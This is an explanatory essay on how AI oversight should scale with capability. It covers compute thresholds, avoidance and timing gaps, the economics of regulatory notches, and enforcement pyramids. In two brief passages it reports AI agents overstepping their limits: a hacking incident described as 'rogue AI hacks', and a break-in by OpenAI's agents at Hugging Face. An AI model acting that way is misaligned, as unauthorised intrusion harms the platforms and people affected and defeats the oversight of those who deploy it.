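# How Oversight of AI Should Grow with Capability, and Where Tiered Rules Leave Gaps

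## What it means for oversight to grow with capability

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) often sort models or their developers into tiers, with heavier duties for the higher tiers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. Some US states have passed laws that also single out developers of the most capable models, known as "frontier" models. Several of those developers have written frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that tie safeguards to what their models can do.

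Tiered rules rest on the principle of proportionality. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, describes this as matching an actor's obligations to the risk that actor poses, while keeping burdens light enough that organisations can comply and still innovate. But risk rises gradually, while duties increase only when a system enters a higher tier, so a system just below a threshold can receive too little oversight.

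### Oversight intensity

Oversight intensity is how much scrutiny and obligation a system or its developer faces. The usual steps, from lightest to heaviest, are disclosure, testing, outside inspection and prior permission.

Disclosure leaves the developer the most freedom. The company chooses its own methods for managing risk and tells the public or an agency what they are. California's 2025 law, SB 53, relies heavily on disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents disclosure as an answer to the problem that legislatures may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. The state therefore first makes companies produce evidence about risk and gives public bodies the power to check it.

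Testing measures what the model itself can do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, distinguishes benchmarking, in which a model is scored on a fixed set of problems, from red-teaming, in which people look for flaws and try to defeat the safeguards. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one, because a better prompt or a little more training may bring the ability out later.

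Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers cannot earn trust through publication alone, because many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose four levels of outside audit. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend a good deal on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. Illinois nonetheless made it a legal duty in July 2026 for AI developers to submit their safety practices to an independent auditor. No other US jurisdiction requires this, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

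The public may not see the evidence behind an inspection's conclusions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its broad conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

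Prior permission is the most burdensome of the usual steps, because the developer may not train or release a model until an authority agrees. A 2024 US proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, combined it with lighter duties. Developers of lower-compute models would have had to register them and run benchmarks, while developers of higher-compute models would have needed a safety plan and a permit.

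These steps make only a rough scale. A demanding test with published results may constrain a developer more than a perfunctory inspection.

### Tiers, thresholds and proxies

A tier is a class of systems or developers with the same duties, and a threshold is the line between two tiers. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity may measure the developer (by number of employees), the cost of making the model, the model's performance on tests, or its impact (by number of users).

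When the quantity becomes known matters as much as what it measures. Before training begins, a developer can estimate how much computing it will use, but it can test a model only once the model exists and count users only after release. A duty about how to handle training data makes little sense if the developer doesn't learn that it applied until the public is using the product.

No regulator can read danger off a dial, so thresholds rest on proxies. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the capability or risk that matters. The commonest in AI law is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, one calculation on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP counts a total, like the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second is a rate, like its speed. Heim and Koessler give a worked case.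 Nvidia's A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running for a week performs

312 × 10¹² × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 such chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks, to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A cutoff like this is called a compute threshold. Reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take ten times as many chips over the same period.

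The case for using compute to set thresholds depends on a series of correlations, each weaker than the one before. More compute, together with more data and a larger model, lowers a model's "loss", its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater possible harm. A capability threshold depends directly on what a model can do, so it avoids the earlier correlations, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly ranks capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a very imperfect one. But capability tests come late, cost more and lack a standard method. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute to serve as a first filter that identifies models for closer examination, with capability tests helping to decide which safeguards those models need. Bommasani and colleagues are more skeptical of compute but reach nearly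 the same conclusion, that if legislators use it at all, it may work best as a cheap initial screen.

Training compute has become less useful even as a screen. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss at the end of pre-training, the first long stage of training on text, does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Any compute count that stops at pre-training also misses this later training. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing legal thresholds leave that computing out. Compute is checkable in principle, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical means of confirming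 the figures that developers report.

### Capability and conduct

How much oversight a system should get because of what it can do is a different question from how a regulator should respond to its developer's behavior, though the two are easy to confuse.

Tiers deal with a model's capability, while enforcement deals with its developer's conduct. A model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws warrants close scrutiny even if its developer has a spotless record, because the developer's honesty is little protection if thieves copy the model. If the maker of a weak model files false reports, a regulator has good reason to warn or fine the company but little reason to make it apply for a permit before training. The best-known enforcement scheme is the enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator begins with persuasion and escalates if the firm does not cooperate.

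Confusing oversight based on capability with oversight based on conduct leads regulators to make two kinds of mistake. They may lighten the duties on a very capable model as a reward for good behaviour, relying on a record that the developer built with weaker models. They may also talk about the upper tier as though it were a punishment, which gives developers another reason to stay out of it.

Capability and conduct cannot be fully separated, because a model's danger depends partly on the company around it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions, since a model can do harm without being released to the public. This is a good reason to examine conduct closely in the upper tier, but it does not show that good conduct can replace scrutiny of a dangerous model. A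 model's capability can set the minimum level of oversight, which can then be increased if the company's conduct is poor.

### Four gaps, one developer

A transition gap is a shortfall in oversight near a threshold. It has four forms, and a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, could encounter all of them. Suppose Larkfield works under a law with a single threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Below the threshold, a developer must publish a short description of each model. Above it, the developer must also test for dangerous abilities, give an outside auditor access and secure the model against theft.

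Larkfield pre-trains its first model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then improves it with fine-tuning and other later work. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can equal a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even a fivefold increase would make the model equivalent to one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the legal threshold. Counting the compute used in the later work would barely change the official total. In 2024 fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Excluding one small robotics model, the largest share Heim and Koessler knew of was about 14 per cent, which would bring Larkfield's total to less than 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The share may well be higher now. The system is dangerous enough for the upper tier, but the compute proxy puts it in the lower one, which is a *measurement gap*. A capability test creates the same gap when it misses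 an ability.

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI's systems. A law can miss an event because of how it defines an incident or a duty, rather than because of a measurement gap, and in that case moving the threshold would not help.

Larkfield plans to train its second model with 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but after its lawyers price the audit, it cuts the run to 9.7 × 10²⁵ and avoids every duty of the upper tier. This is an *avoidance gap*. Larkfield might instead have lowered the figure only on paper, through what *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls "creative ways" of accounting for compute. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because training with less compute produces a weaker model. That must be true of a large cut, but Larkfield's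 is small. At the fourfold yearly growth in training compute that they report, using a quarter less sets a developer back about two and a half months. Economists call such a jump in cost a notch, and they call it bunching when many firms stay just below one. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts ideas from bank regulation, expects fixed thresholds to encourage this sort of behaviour. An outsider who sees only the final compute figure cannot tell whether Larkfield was avoiding the law or saving money.

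The third model, at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, exceeds the threshold however its compute is counted. Training passes 10²⁶ in March, but the auditor cannot start until June and the engineers do not finish the new security system until September. For six months the model belongs to the upper tier but lacks the safeguards that tier requires, which is a *timing gap*. Larkfield could have foreseen this gap because it knew its compute budget in advance. With a capability threshold, the date of crossing may itself be disputed. In early November 2026 Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its own policy, which applies when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress in capabilities. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's assessment of the company as showing that it had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not seen the unredacted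 version, and METR itself describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several interpretations.

A state agency has supervised Larkfield so far, and a new federal office takes over on 1 January. The state inspectors finish their work on the company in November, but the federal office has no technical staff until April. When Larkfield releases its fourth model in February, it files its test results as required, but nobody reads them. This is a *handover gap*, and it can open even if the developer does everything right. One could open in the United States. Dunne's article for the GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a presidential order of December 2025 that uses the threat of lost federal funding to deter state AI laws, and a draft bill of June 2026 that would turn the regime of California, New York and Illinois into a federal one. Whether scrutiny would lapse during the change depends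 on the transitional arrangements.

Distinguishing the four problems matters because fixing one may not fix another. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have covered both the model whose compute was undercounted under the law and the one that Larkfield trimmed. It would not have made the auditor available in March or provided the federal office with staff.

### Evidence from finance and the environment

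Much of the best evidence on behaviour near thresholds comes from finance and environmental regulation, because AI thresholds are few and recent. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, dates California's law to 29 September 2025 and New York's to 19 December, with an amendment the following March. An earlier federal threshold, set by executive order in 2023, ended when President Trump revoked the order. The AI record is therefore short and covers only a handful of developers, whereas banks, factories and farms have lived with thresholds for decades and are numerous enough for statistical study. They also face a similar choice between bearing the costs of the upper tier and staying below it. The main difference is that a firm's size is easier to measure than a model's capability and changes more slowly. A bank's assets are in its accounts, and a bank that grows by 10 per cent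 a year takes about seven years to double. Capability has no agreed unit, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report from METR's evaluations of public models that the capabilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. Findings about avoidance should therefore carry over best, especially to compute thresholds, since a developer knows its own compute much as a bank knows its assets. Evidence from the older fields probably understates the problems of measurement and timing for AI.

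## Why regulators draw lines, and how firms should respond in theory

A regulator could put the same duties on every firm, or fit each firm's duties to the exact harm it might do. Tiers are a compromise between the two, and economists have defended them mainly on grounds of cost.

### Fixed costs and scarce inspectors

Much of the cost of complying with a rule does not depend on the size of the firm. A firm has to read the rule, set up a reporting system and hire an auditor whether it has fifty customers or fifty million. Suppose an audit costs $3 million at any firm and prevents harm worth 1 per cent of the firm's revenue. The audit is then worth its cost only at firms with revenue above $300 million. *Does Size Matter?* (Bradford, 2004) reviewed research on compliance costs and found these economies of scale, which persisted after firms had adjusted to a new rule. In Bradford's model, they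 make it efficient to exempt small firms or give them lighter duties. If a rule had no fixed costs, whether to treat small firms differently would depend on the particular costs and benefits, but such rules are rare, since even finding out what a rule requires costs something.

Enforcement uses the regulator's money and staff time too. An inspector who spends a week at a small workshop can't spend it at a refinery. In the model that Brock and Evans (1985) present in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, firms differ in managerial ability, the regulator taxes harmful activity, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money. When larger firms can comply at a lower cost relative to their size, tiered rules may, under certain circumstances, be "Pareto-superior" to uniform ones, which means that somebody gains and nobody loses. Brock and Evans also suggest improvements to the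 tiers that governments use.

Both arguments assume that the benefit of oversight grows with whatever quantity regulators use to set the tiers. Revenue would be a poor basis for AI tiers, because a company with few customers can build a very capable model.

Brock and Evans also make the regulator's job easier than it is. Kaplow (2017) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that the government in their model can observe each firm's type and, with a free choice of tools, could have dictated efficient behaviour. Real regulators instead see a firm's size, which the firm chooses.

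### What an exemption does to firms on both sides of the line

Kaplow's 2019 journal article starts from that difficulty. In its model, firms sell at a fixed price and have different production costs, which the regulator cannot see. Each unit of output harms outsiders. Regulation reduces the harm per unit without eliminating it, and it costs the firm a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. Firms whose output is at or below a set level are exempt.

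The firms sort themselves into three groups. The most efficient accept regulation and produce the same amount as they would without an exemption. Moderately efficient firms cluster at the exemption level. The least efficient stay below it and behave as if the regulation did not exist.

Compared with a rule that covers everyone, an exemption therefore distorts output in both directions. Some firms in the cluster shrink to escape regulation. The rest of the cluster, and every firm below it, produce more, and some of them would have closed under a universal rule. Harmful activity shifts towards the firms with the lightest duties. Kaplow mentions China's decision, reported in 2015, to shut small businesses that accounted for a vastly disproportionate share of water pollution.

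It would be natural to count every firm that shrinks to escape regulation as a failure of the rule. Kaplow shows that this is a mistake, because the firm's output becomes dirtier but there is less of it. Write *q*<sub>R</sub> for what the firm would produce under regulation and *h*<sub>R</sub> for the harm each of those units does, and write *q*<sub>E</sub> and *h*<sub>N</sub> for the exempt level of output and the harm per unregulated unit. Shrinking reduces total harm if

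*h*<sub>N</sub> × *q*<sub>E</sub> < *h*<sub>R</sub> × *q*<sub>R</sub>.

Say a regulated unit does $1 of harm and an unregulated one does $3. A firm that makes 500 regulated units does $500 of harm. If it cuts output to 100 units to become exempt, the harm falls to $300. If it only has to cut output to 400 units, the harm rises to $1,200.

This comparison includes only harm, because the firm at the margin would save as much in compliance costs by shrinking rather than growing as it would lose in profit. This leads to Kaplow's most surprising result. Higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a higher exemption, and the best exemption can be zero however expensive compliance is.

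The inequality also applies to Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that cut a training run by a quarter to avoid an audit. If harm were proportional to compute, that cut would increase total harm whenever the upper tier's duties would have reduced harm per unit of compute by more than about 25 per cent. Harm is unlikely to be so neatly proportional, and Kaplow's model concerns factories and the like. But retreating below a threshold is harmful when it removes most of the oversight and barely changes the product.

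### The arithmetic of stopping short

The lines that cause these retreats are notches, which Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, finds in a wide range of tax policies. At a notch the total tax bill jumps, whereas at a kink only the rate on additional income changes. A tax that rises from 20 to 30 per cent on income above $50,000 has a kink there, because the next dollar earned costs 30 cents in tax. If the higher rate applied to all income once it passed $50,000, the tax would have a notch, and that dollar would add more than $5,000 to the bill.

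To see who stops at a notch, suppose a firm would like to be *d* units larger than the line allows. Stopping at the line costs it *d*² in lost profit, in millions of dollars, and crossing the line costs *F* in compliance. The firm stops if

*d*² < *F*, or *d* < √*F*.

The loss grows with the square of the shortfall because profit peaks at the firm's preferred size and changes little near that peak. Falling short by a tenth of a unit costs the firm $10,000, while falling short by three units costs it $9 million.

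Let *F* be 4. Every firm with *d* below 2 stops at the line. A firm that wants to be 1.9 units larger gives up $3.61 million to save $4 million. One that wants to be 2.1 units larger would have to give up $4.41 million, so it pays the $4 million and grows to its preferred size. No firm stays in the two units just above the line. The avoidance gap is that the firms that would have been there stop at the line instead, nearly as large as they wished to be and with none of the upper tier's duties.

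Any compliance cost, however small, causes some avoidance, because a firm with a small enough *d* loses almost nothing by stopping. The gap also shrinks more slowly than the cost, so cutting *F* by three-quarters, from 4 to 1, only halves the range of firms that stop.

The model assumes that a company's loss from holding back grows with the square of the shortfall in capability, which may understate the loss for AI developers. A company whose customers leave for a slightly better rival loses a lot from a small shortfall, so more such companies will cross the line than under the model's assumption. The model also leaves out any benefit of being in the upper tier, such as the trust of cautious customers.

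### Smaller steps and slopes

A regulator might divide the $4 million into two steps of $2 million at different sizes. Firms then stop at a step if *d* is below √2, about 1.41, so the largest retreat shrinks by 0.59 units. But with two steps, the range of preferred sizes at which firms retreat grows from 2 units to 2.83. This holds only if the steps are at least 1.41 units apart, because otherwise some firms would retreat past both.

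On a sloped schedule, duties grow with size. Suppose they cost $1 million for each unit above the line, up to the same total of $4 million. The first bit of shrinking costs almost nothing and each further bit costs more, so a firm stops at half a unit, where the next bit would cost as much as it saves. Firms that want to be less than half a unit above the line shrink to the line. Larger firms, up to 4.25 units above it, shrink by half a unit and keep most of their duties. Firms that want to be even larger do not shrink.

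The table compares the three schedules, with firms spread evenly at one per unit of preferred size. "Duties escaped" means the duties firms would bear at their preferred sizes minus the duties they actually bear.

| Schedule | Range of preferred sizes that retreat | Largest retreat | Total retreat | Duties escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of $4m | 2.00 units | 2.00 units | 2 units | $8.0m |
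| Two steps of $2m | 2.83 units | 1.41 units | 2 units | $5.7m |
| Slope of $1m per unit | 4.25 units | 0.50 units | 2 units | $2.0m |

Total retreat is the same in every row because a firm's whole burden, duties plus lost profit, has to climb from zero to $4 million on every schedule, and for each extra unit of preferred size it grows by twice the firm's retreat. Gentler schedules spread the same total retreat over more firms, and each of those firms escapes less oversight.

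But less avoidance does not guarantee more oversight. Firms that want to be up to 4.25 units above the line bear $9 million of duties in total under the single step and only about $7 million under the slope, because the slope puts lighter duties on firms that would have crossed anyway. The regulator can make up the difference by starting the slope two units lower, though this would put duties on firms that had none.

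Lawyers have had the same argument in other terms. Adam Kolber, a law professor, introduced the distinction in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014). A law is smooth if a gradual change in the facts gradually changes the legal result, as with a dimmer, and bumpy if the result changes all at once, as with an ordinary light switch. Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, contrasts a flat $100 fine for speeding with one of $10 for every mile per hour over the limit. Higher stakes make bumpiness harder to defend. In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a sentence, but selling them at 1,001 feet adds nothing.

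Bumpy rules are especially risky when nobody is sure where the line belongs. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, argues that slightly misplacing the line makes the result only slightly wrong under a smooth rule, but can make it very wrong under a bumpy one. Compute thresholds are a good example, since no one has shown that danger begins at 10²⁵ FLOP rather than at half or twice that figure.

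Kolber accepts that bumpy rules can make cases cheaper to decide, limit officials' discretion and give people clear notice of where they stand. An official applying a line needs to know only which side a firm is on, so most firms never have to argue about their exact size. Under a slope, officials need an accurate figure for every firm, and every dispute about measurement affects a firm's duties, if only slightly.

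Some duties are also indivisible. Shaviro (2010), a blogger writing about Slemrod's work, doubts that an ideal pollution tax would contain notches, because harm rarely jumps at a particular point. Shaviro accepts two justifications for them: continuous measurement may be too costly or impossible, or the outcome itself may be indivisible, as when only one candidate can win an election. A licence is indivisible in this way, because a developer either has permission to train a model or does not. The number of tests, the hours an inspector spends on site and the size of a fee can all vary by degrees.

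Fox and Goldin (2020), in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law*, conclude that tax authorities could frequently replace sharp lines with sliding scales, and that the scales would often serve the law's purposes better. Tax is an easier case than AI, though, because money is easy to divide. AI rules impose a mix of requirements, and the divisible duties could follow a sliding scale even where permission has to depend on a sharp line.

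### How researchers detect avoidance

If the notch model is right, avoidance should leave too many firms at the line and too few just above it. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, developed a method based on this pattern, using income tax in Pakistan. Each bracket's rate there applied to a person's entire income, so every boundary was a notch.

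Their 2012 draft, *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, counts taxpayers in income bands 100 rupees wide. It sets aside the bands near the boundary, where avoidance may have distorted the numbers, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. Extending the curve across the omitted bands gives the counterfactual density, an estimate of how many taxpayers would have been there without the notch. The excess mass is the surplus of actual taxpayers over the curve just below the boundary, and the missing mass is the shortfall above it.

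A notch in a tax schedule also creates incomes that nobody should choose. Suppose the tax rate on all income rises from 5 to 7 per cent once income exceeds 500,000 rupees. Someone who earns exactly 500,000 keeps 475,000, while someone who earns 505,000 keeps 469,650. Anyone earning between 500,000 and about 510,750 rupees takes home less than they would at 500,000. If everyone understood the schedule and could adjust freely, these bands would be empty. In Pakistan, about 90 per cent of wage earners in such bands had not moved, nor had 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed. Kleven and Waseem attribute much of this to people not understanding or noticing the tax, and they use the share who stayed put to correct their estimates. If only a tenth of wage earners were able to respond, the full response would be ten times the observed one. AI developers have lawyers to read the statute, so they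 are probably more like the tenth who moved.

The Pakistani data also provide a test of slopes. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose an alternative schedule with kinks in place of notches. The excess and missing mass disappeared where notches were removed, and any bunching at the new kinks was too small to be statistically significant. Notches can also draw firms upwards when the favourable treatment is above the line. Gerster and Lamp (2024), in *Energy Tax Exemptions and Industrial Production*, studied German factories that could escape an electricity tax. Exempt plants used more electricity, and the effect was larger when the exemption had a notch, which meant that a plant passing the threshold saved tax on electricity it would have used anyway.

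The counterfactual curve is the weak point of the method, because nobody observes the distribution without the line. According to *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches* (2022), a pile-up is compelling evidence of some response if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. The size of the response is harder to establish. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) proves that a kink alone cannot establish it without further assumptions, because a pile-up may mean that people respond strongly or that many of them would have been near the line anyway. A notch can establish the size, because the width of the empty stretch above the line gives additional information.

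The choice of assumptions can change the estimate a good deal. Bertanha and colleagues re-examined a well-known study of a US tax credit for low earners, which measured the percentage change in reported income when people keep 1 per cent more of each extra dollar. For married people who were self-employed, the usual method gave 0.77. A model that accounted for personal characteristics gave 0.55, and a more cautious method showed only that the figure was at least 0.48. In a standard model of taxation, using 0.48 instead of 0.77 would raise the best top tax rate from 37 to 48 per cent. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (2026) confirms that, at kinks, responses of different strengths can produce exactly the same observed distribution. Data from before a line existed or moved give a better idea of what the distribution would have looked like without it.

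Firms in a pile-up may have shrunk or may have changed only the figures they reported, and even a well-measured pile-up does not show which. Kleven and Waseem could separate the two for wage earners, whose employers reported wages independently, and judged about two-thirds of the response to be real. Most training runs have no such second source. The method also misses firms that left the market, or never entered it, because of the line.

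Round numbers also make it harder to tell whether a developer is deliberately staying below a threshold. People tend to report incomes in round figures even when no tax boundary is nearby, and Kleven and Waseem had to adjust for this. The main compute thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, are round numbers, so a developer might choose an amount of compute near one of them for convenience. With thousands of firms, a researcher could check whether they cluster more around the thresholds than around round numbers with no legal meaning. There are too few frontier developers for that, so the evidence has to come from internal documents or the timing of a company's decisions.

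## Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

A notch model treats the duties above a line as a fixed cost that every firm in the upper tier pays. The actual cost depends on how the regulator enforces those duties. For a long time, many scholars thought that companies obey the law only when they fear punishment, while most regulators relied on persuasion. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) argues that punishment and persuasion each fail if a regulator uses the same one every time.

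Their case draws on interviews and observation in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. The managers they describe wanted both to make money and to do their jobs responsibly, and the balance varied between people and between occasions. If a regulator only persuades, managers who are thinking of profit will take advantage. If it only punishes, it insults managers who would have complied willingly, and firms start to hunt for loopholes. Punishment is also expensive, and a mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. So the regulator should begin with persuasion, get tougher if the firm refuses to cooperate, and relent once it does.

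Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who drew on his experience at the US price-control agency during the Second World War. He estimated that about 20 per cent of firms would comply with any rule, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would comply as long as the threat to punish the 5 per cent was credible. These figures are his impressions, not survey results, but they show why a regulator that mostly persuades still needs sanctions.

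### Two pyramids

Ayres and Braithwaite's example of an enforcement pyramid has six layers: persuasion, a warning letter, a civil penalty, criminal prosecution, licence suspension and permanent loss of the licence. The layers narrow towards the top because the regulator should use the severe sanctions least.

The middle layers matter because a single drastic sanction is hard to use. A regulator whose only real power is to take a television station off the air can't do so over a minor breach, because politicians and the public would not accept it. The station knows this and can ignore the threat. Similarly, police may decline to arrest drunk drivers if the law makes prison mandatory.

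A separate pyramid of regulatory strategies applies to a whole industry and begins with self-regulation. If firms abuse that freedom, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. Above that come ordinary government rules, first with punishment at officials' discretion and then with automatic punishment. An industry association that fears this escalation has a reason to discipline its members. California's SB 53 lies between the bottom two layers because large developers must publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but no agency approves the frameworks first.

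Both pyramids depend on a severe measure held in reserve. Ayres and Braithwaite use the term "benign big gun" for an agency with enormous powers that it hardly ever uses. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group of such agencies, including the central bank, which could take over other banks, and safety regulators that could keep a new drug or car off the market. From this, Ayres and Braithwaite predict that the heavier the top sanction, the more cases a regulator will settle at the bottom of the pyramid. The Australian data were not enough to test this prediction because they did not include how well each agency achieved its goals. Researchers have since tested parts of the theory elsewhere.

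A regulator with weak sanctions can sometimes bluff. British water-pollution inspectors could threaten only trivial fines, so they emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court. Ayres and Braithwaite doubt that such a bluff would last where companies are quick to litigate, as in the United States.

Regular, friendly dealings also make it easier for firms to capture or corrupt the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which makes public interest groups a third party to negotiations between the regulator and the firm. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, that without some third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. In AI, an outside group would need to see the evidence to fill this role. A group that had only the redacted version of METR's assessment of Anthropic would have had little evidence to use in negotiations.

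### The enforcement game

Ayres and Braithwaite took the economic half of their argument from Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), which models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by not cooperating, although both would do better if both cooperated.

The numbers are loosely based on two air-pollution cases in California. In one, the company and the agency agreed on a change to production that cost less than the equipment the law required and cut pollution more. In the other, the two sides fought for years over a similar rule, and the company eventually installed expensive equipment and ran it as inefficiently as it could. Scholz estimated payoffs for these two outcomes and invented the other two. Each cell below gives the firm's annual cost, then the pollution the agency prevents.

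| | Flexible enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2m; 100 tons | $4m; 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1m; 50 tons | $3m; 75 tons |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, evading saves the firm $1 million and being strict lets the agency prevent 25 more tons, whatever the other does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, which costs the firm $3 million and prevents 75 tons, though both would prefer a cost of $2 million and 100 tons prevented.

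Repetition can rescue cooperation if the agency plays tit for tat. It starts out flexible. After that it is strict with a firm that evaded in the previous round and flexible with one that complied. Let *w* be what a dollar in the next round is worth to the firm today, allowing for the cost of capital and for the chance that there will be no next round. A firm that evades once and then goes back to complying saves $1 million now. In the next round it complies while the agency is strict, which costs $4 million instead of $2 million. Evading once is a mistake if

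1 < 2*w*, or *w* > 0.5.

A firm that always evades saves $1 million now and pays an extra $1 million in every later round. In millions of dollars, those later losses are worth *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*), which also exceeds the initial saving when *w* is above 0.5. Scholz puts *w* at 0.8 for a typical industrial company, so complying is cheaper. More complicated patterns of evasion do no better, a result Scholz takes from the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

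The next table compares tit for tat with constant leniency and constant punishment, assuming that the firm chooses its cheapest response.

| Agency's approach | Firm's best response | Firm's cost per round | Pollution prevented per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flexible | Evade | $1m | 50 tons |
| Always strict | Evade | $3m | 75 tons |
| Tit for tat, with *w* above 0.5 | Comply | $2m | 100 tons |

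A firm has no incentive to comply with an agency that is always lenient or always punishes, because the agency will treat it the same whether it complies or evades. Only tit for tat makes the agency's response depend on what the firm does.

Real firms can also negotiate, which gives them a reason to delay compliance. Delay postpones the cost and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite present the pyramid as the answer, since penalties and inspections increase for as long as the firm delays.

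### Whether advanced AI meets the conditions

The argument holds only if the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly, the regulator can see what the firm did, the firm believes the threat of harsher sanctions, and the regulator has time to escalate.

The few developers of frontier AI release new models often and can expect to deal with regulators repeatedly for years. But *w* depends on the chance that these dealings continue. If a developer sees a 40 per cent chance that a federal law will replace its state regulator before the next round, and expects the new regulator to ignore its record, *w* falls from 0.8 to 0.48 and evasion becomes the better choice. A developer that thinks its next model will decide who wins the market would care even less about later rounds.

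Visibility is harder, because AI developers can do much of what matters inside the company, where regulators may never see it. Scholz treats poor information as a longer round, since an agency can't respond until it knows what the firm did. If finding out takes two years instead of one, *w* drops from 0.8 to 0.64. At three years it is about 0.51, and at four it is about 0.41, which is too low for cooperation.

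Incident reports help regulators only if the law's definition of an incident covers what happened. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" by four kinds of harm, and that this definition was written for finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. Only one kind, serious harm to property or the environment, might plausibly cover the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Regulators can also learn from insiders. Ayres and Braithwaite report that staff in nursing homes and mines often took inspectors aside to point out problems, and that friendly inspectors got more information than stern ones.

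The extra $2 million in Scholz's game deters a firm only if the firm believes the agency will retaliate. With *w* at 0.8, a firm considering a single evasion will comply only if it puts the chance of retaliation above 62.5 per cent. Withdrawing a popular AI model would be at least as hard as taking a television station off the air, because customers would lose a product they rely on. Withdrawal would also achieve little if the developer had already published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, since anyone with a copy could keep running the model. For most breaches, a large fine is a more credible threat.

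The enforcement pyramid works only if the agency has time to escalate, and of the pyramid's conditions, this is the one advanced AI is most likely not to meet. Under tit for tat, a determined evader succeeds once before the agency responds. In the pollution example, the agency loses 50 tons of pollution reduction, which it can make up later, but an AI failure may be irreversible. If the agency discounts the future at the same rate as the firm, tit for tat prevents the equivalent of 500 tons in total, 125 more than constant strict enforcement. But if leniency in the first round risked a disaster as bad as a million tons of pollution, and strict enforcement would have prevented it, a risk above 1 in 8,000 would outweigh the 125-ton gain.

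Nobody knows the right figures for AI, but the calculation shows that a small risk is enough to reverse the result. Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to escalate patiently, giving firms plenty of warning and time to comply at each step, because firms will then see the process as fair. A regulator facing a dangerous model may not have time to escalate this way.

### Starting higher up

Braithwaite (2005) argues in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* that regulators should presumptively try dialogue before moving up the pyramid, even when the stakes are grave. This presumption applies even to a nuclear operator that flouts its safety obligations and puts thousands of lives at risk. Compelling reasons can override it, but the seriousness of the breach does not do so automatically.

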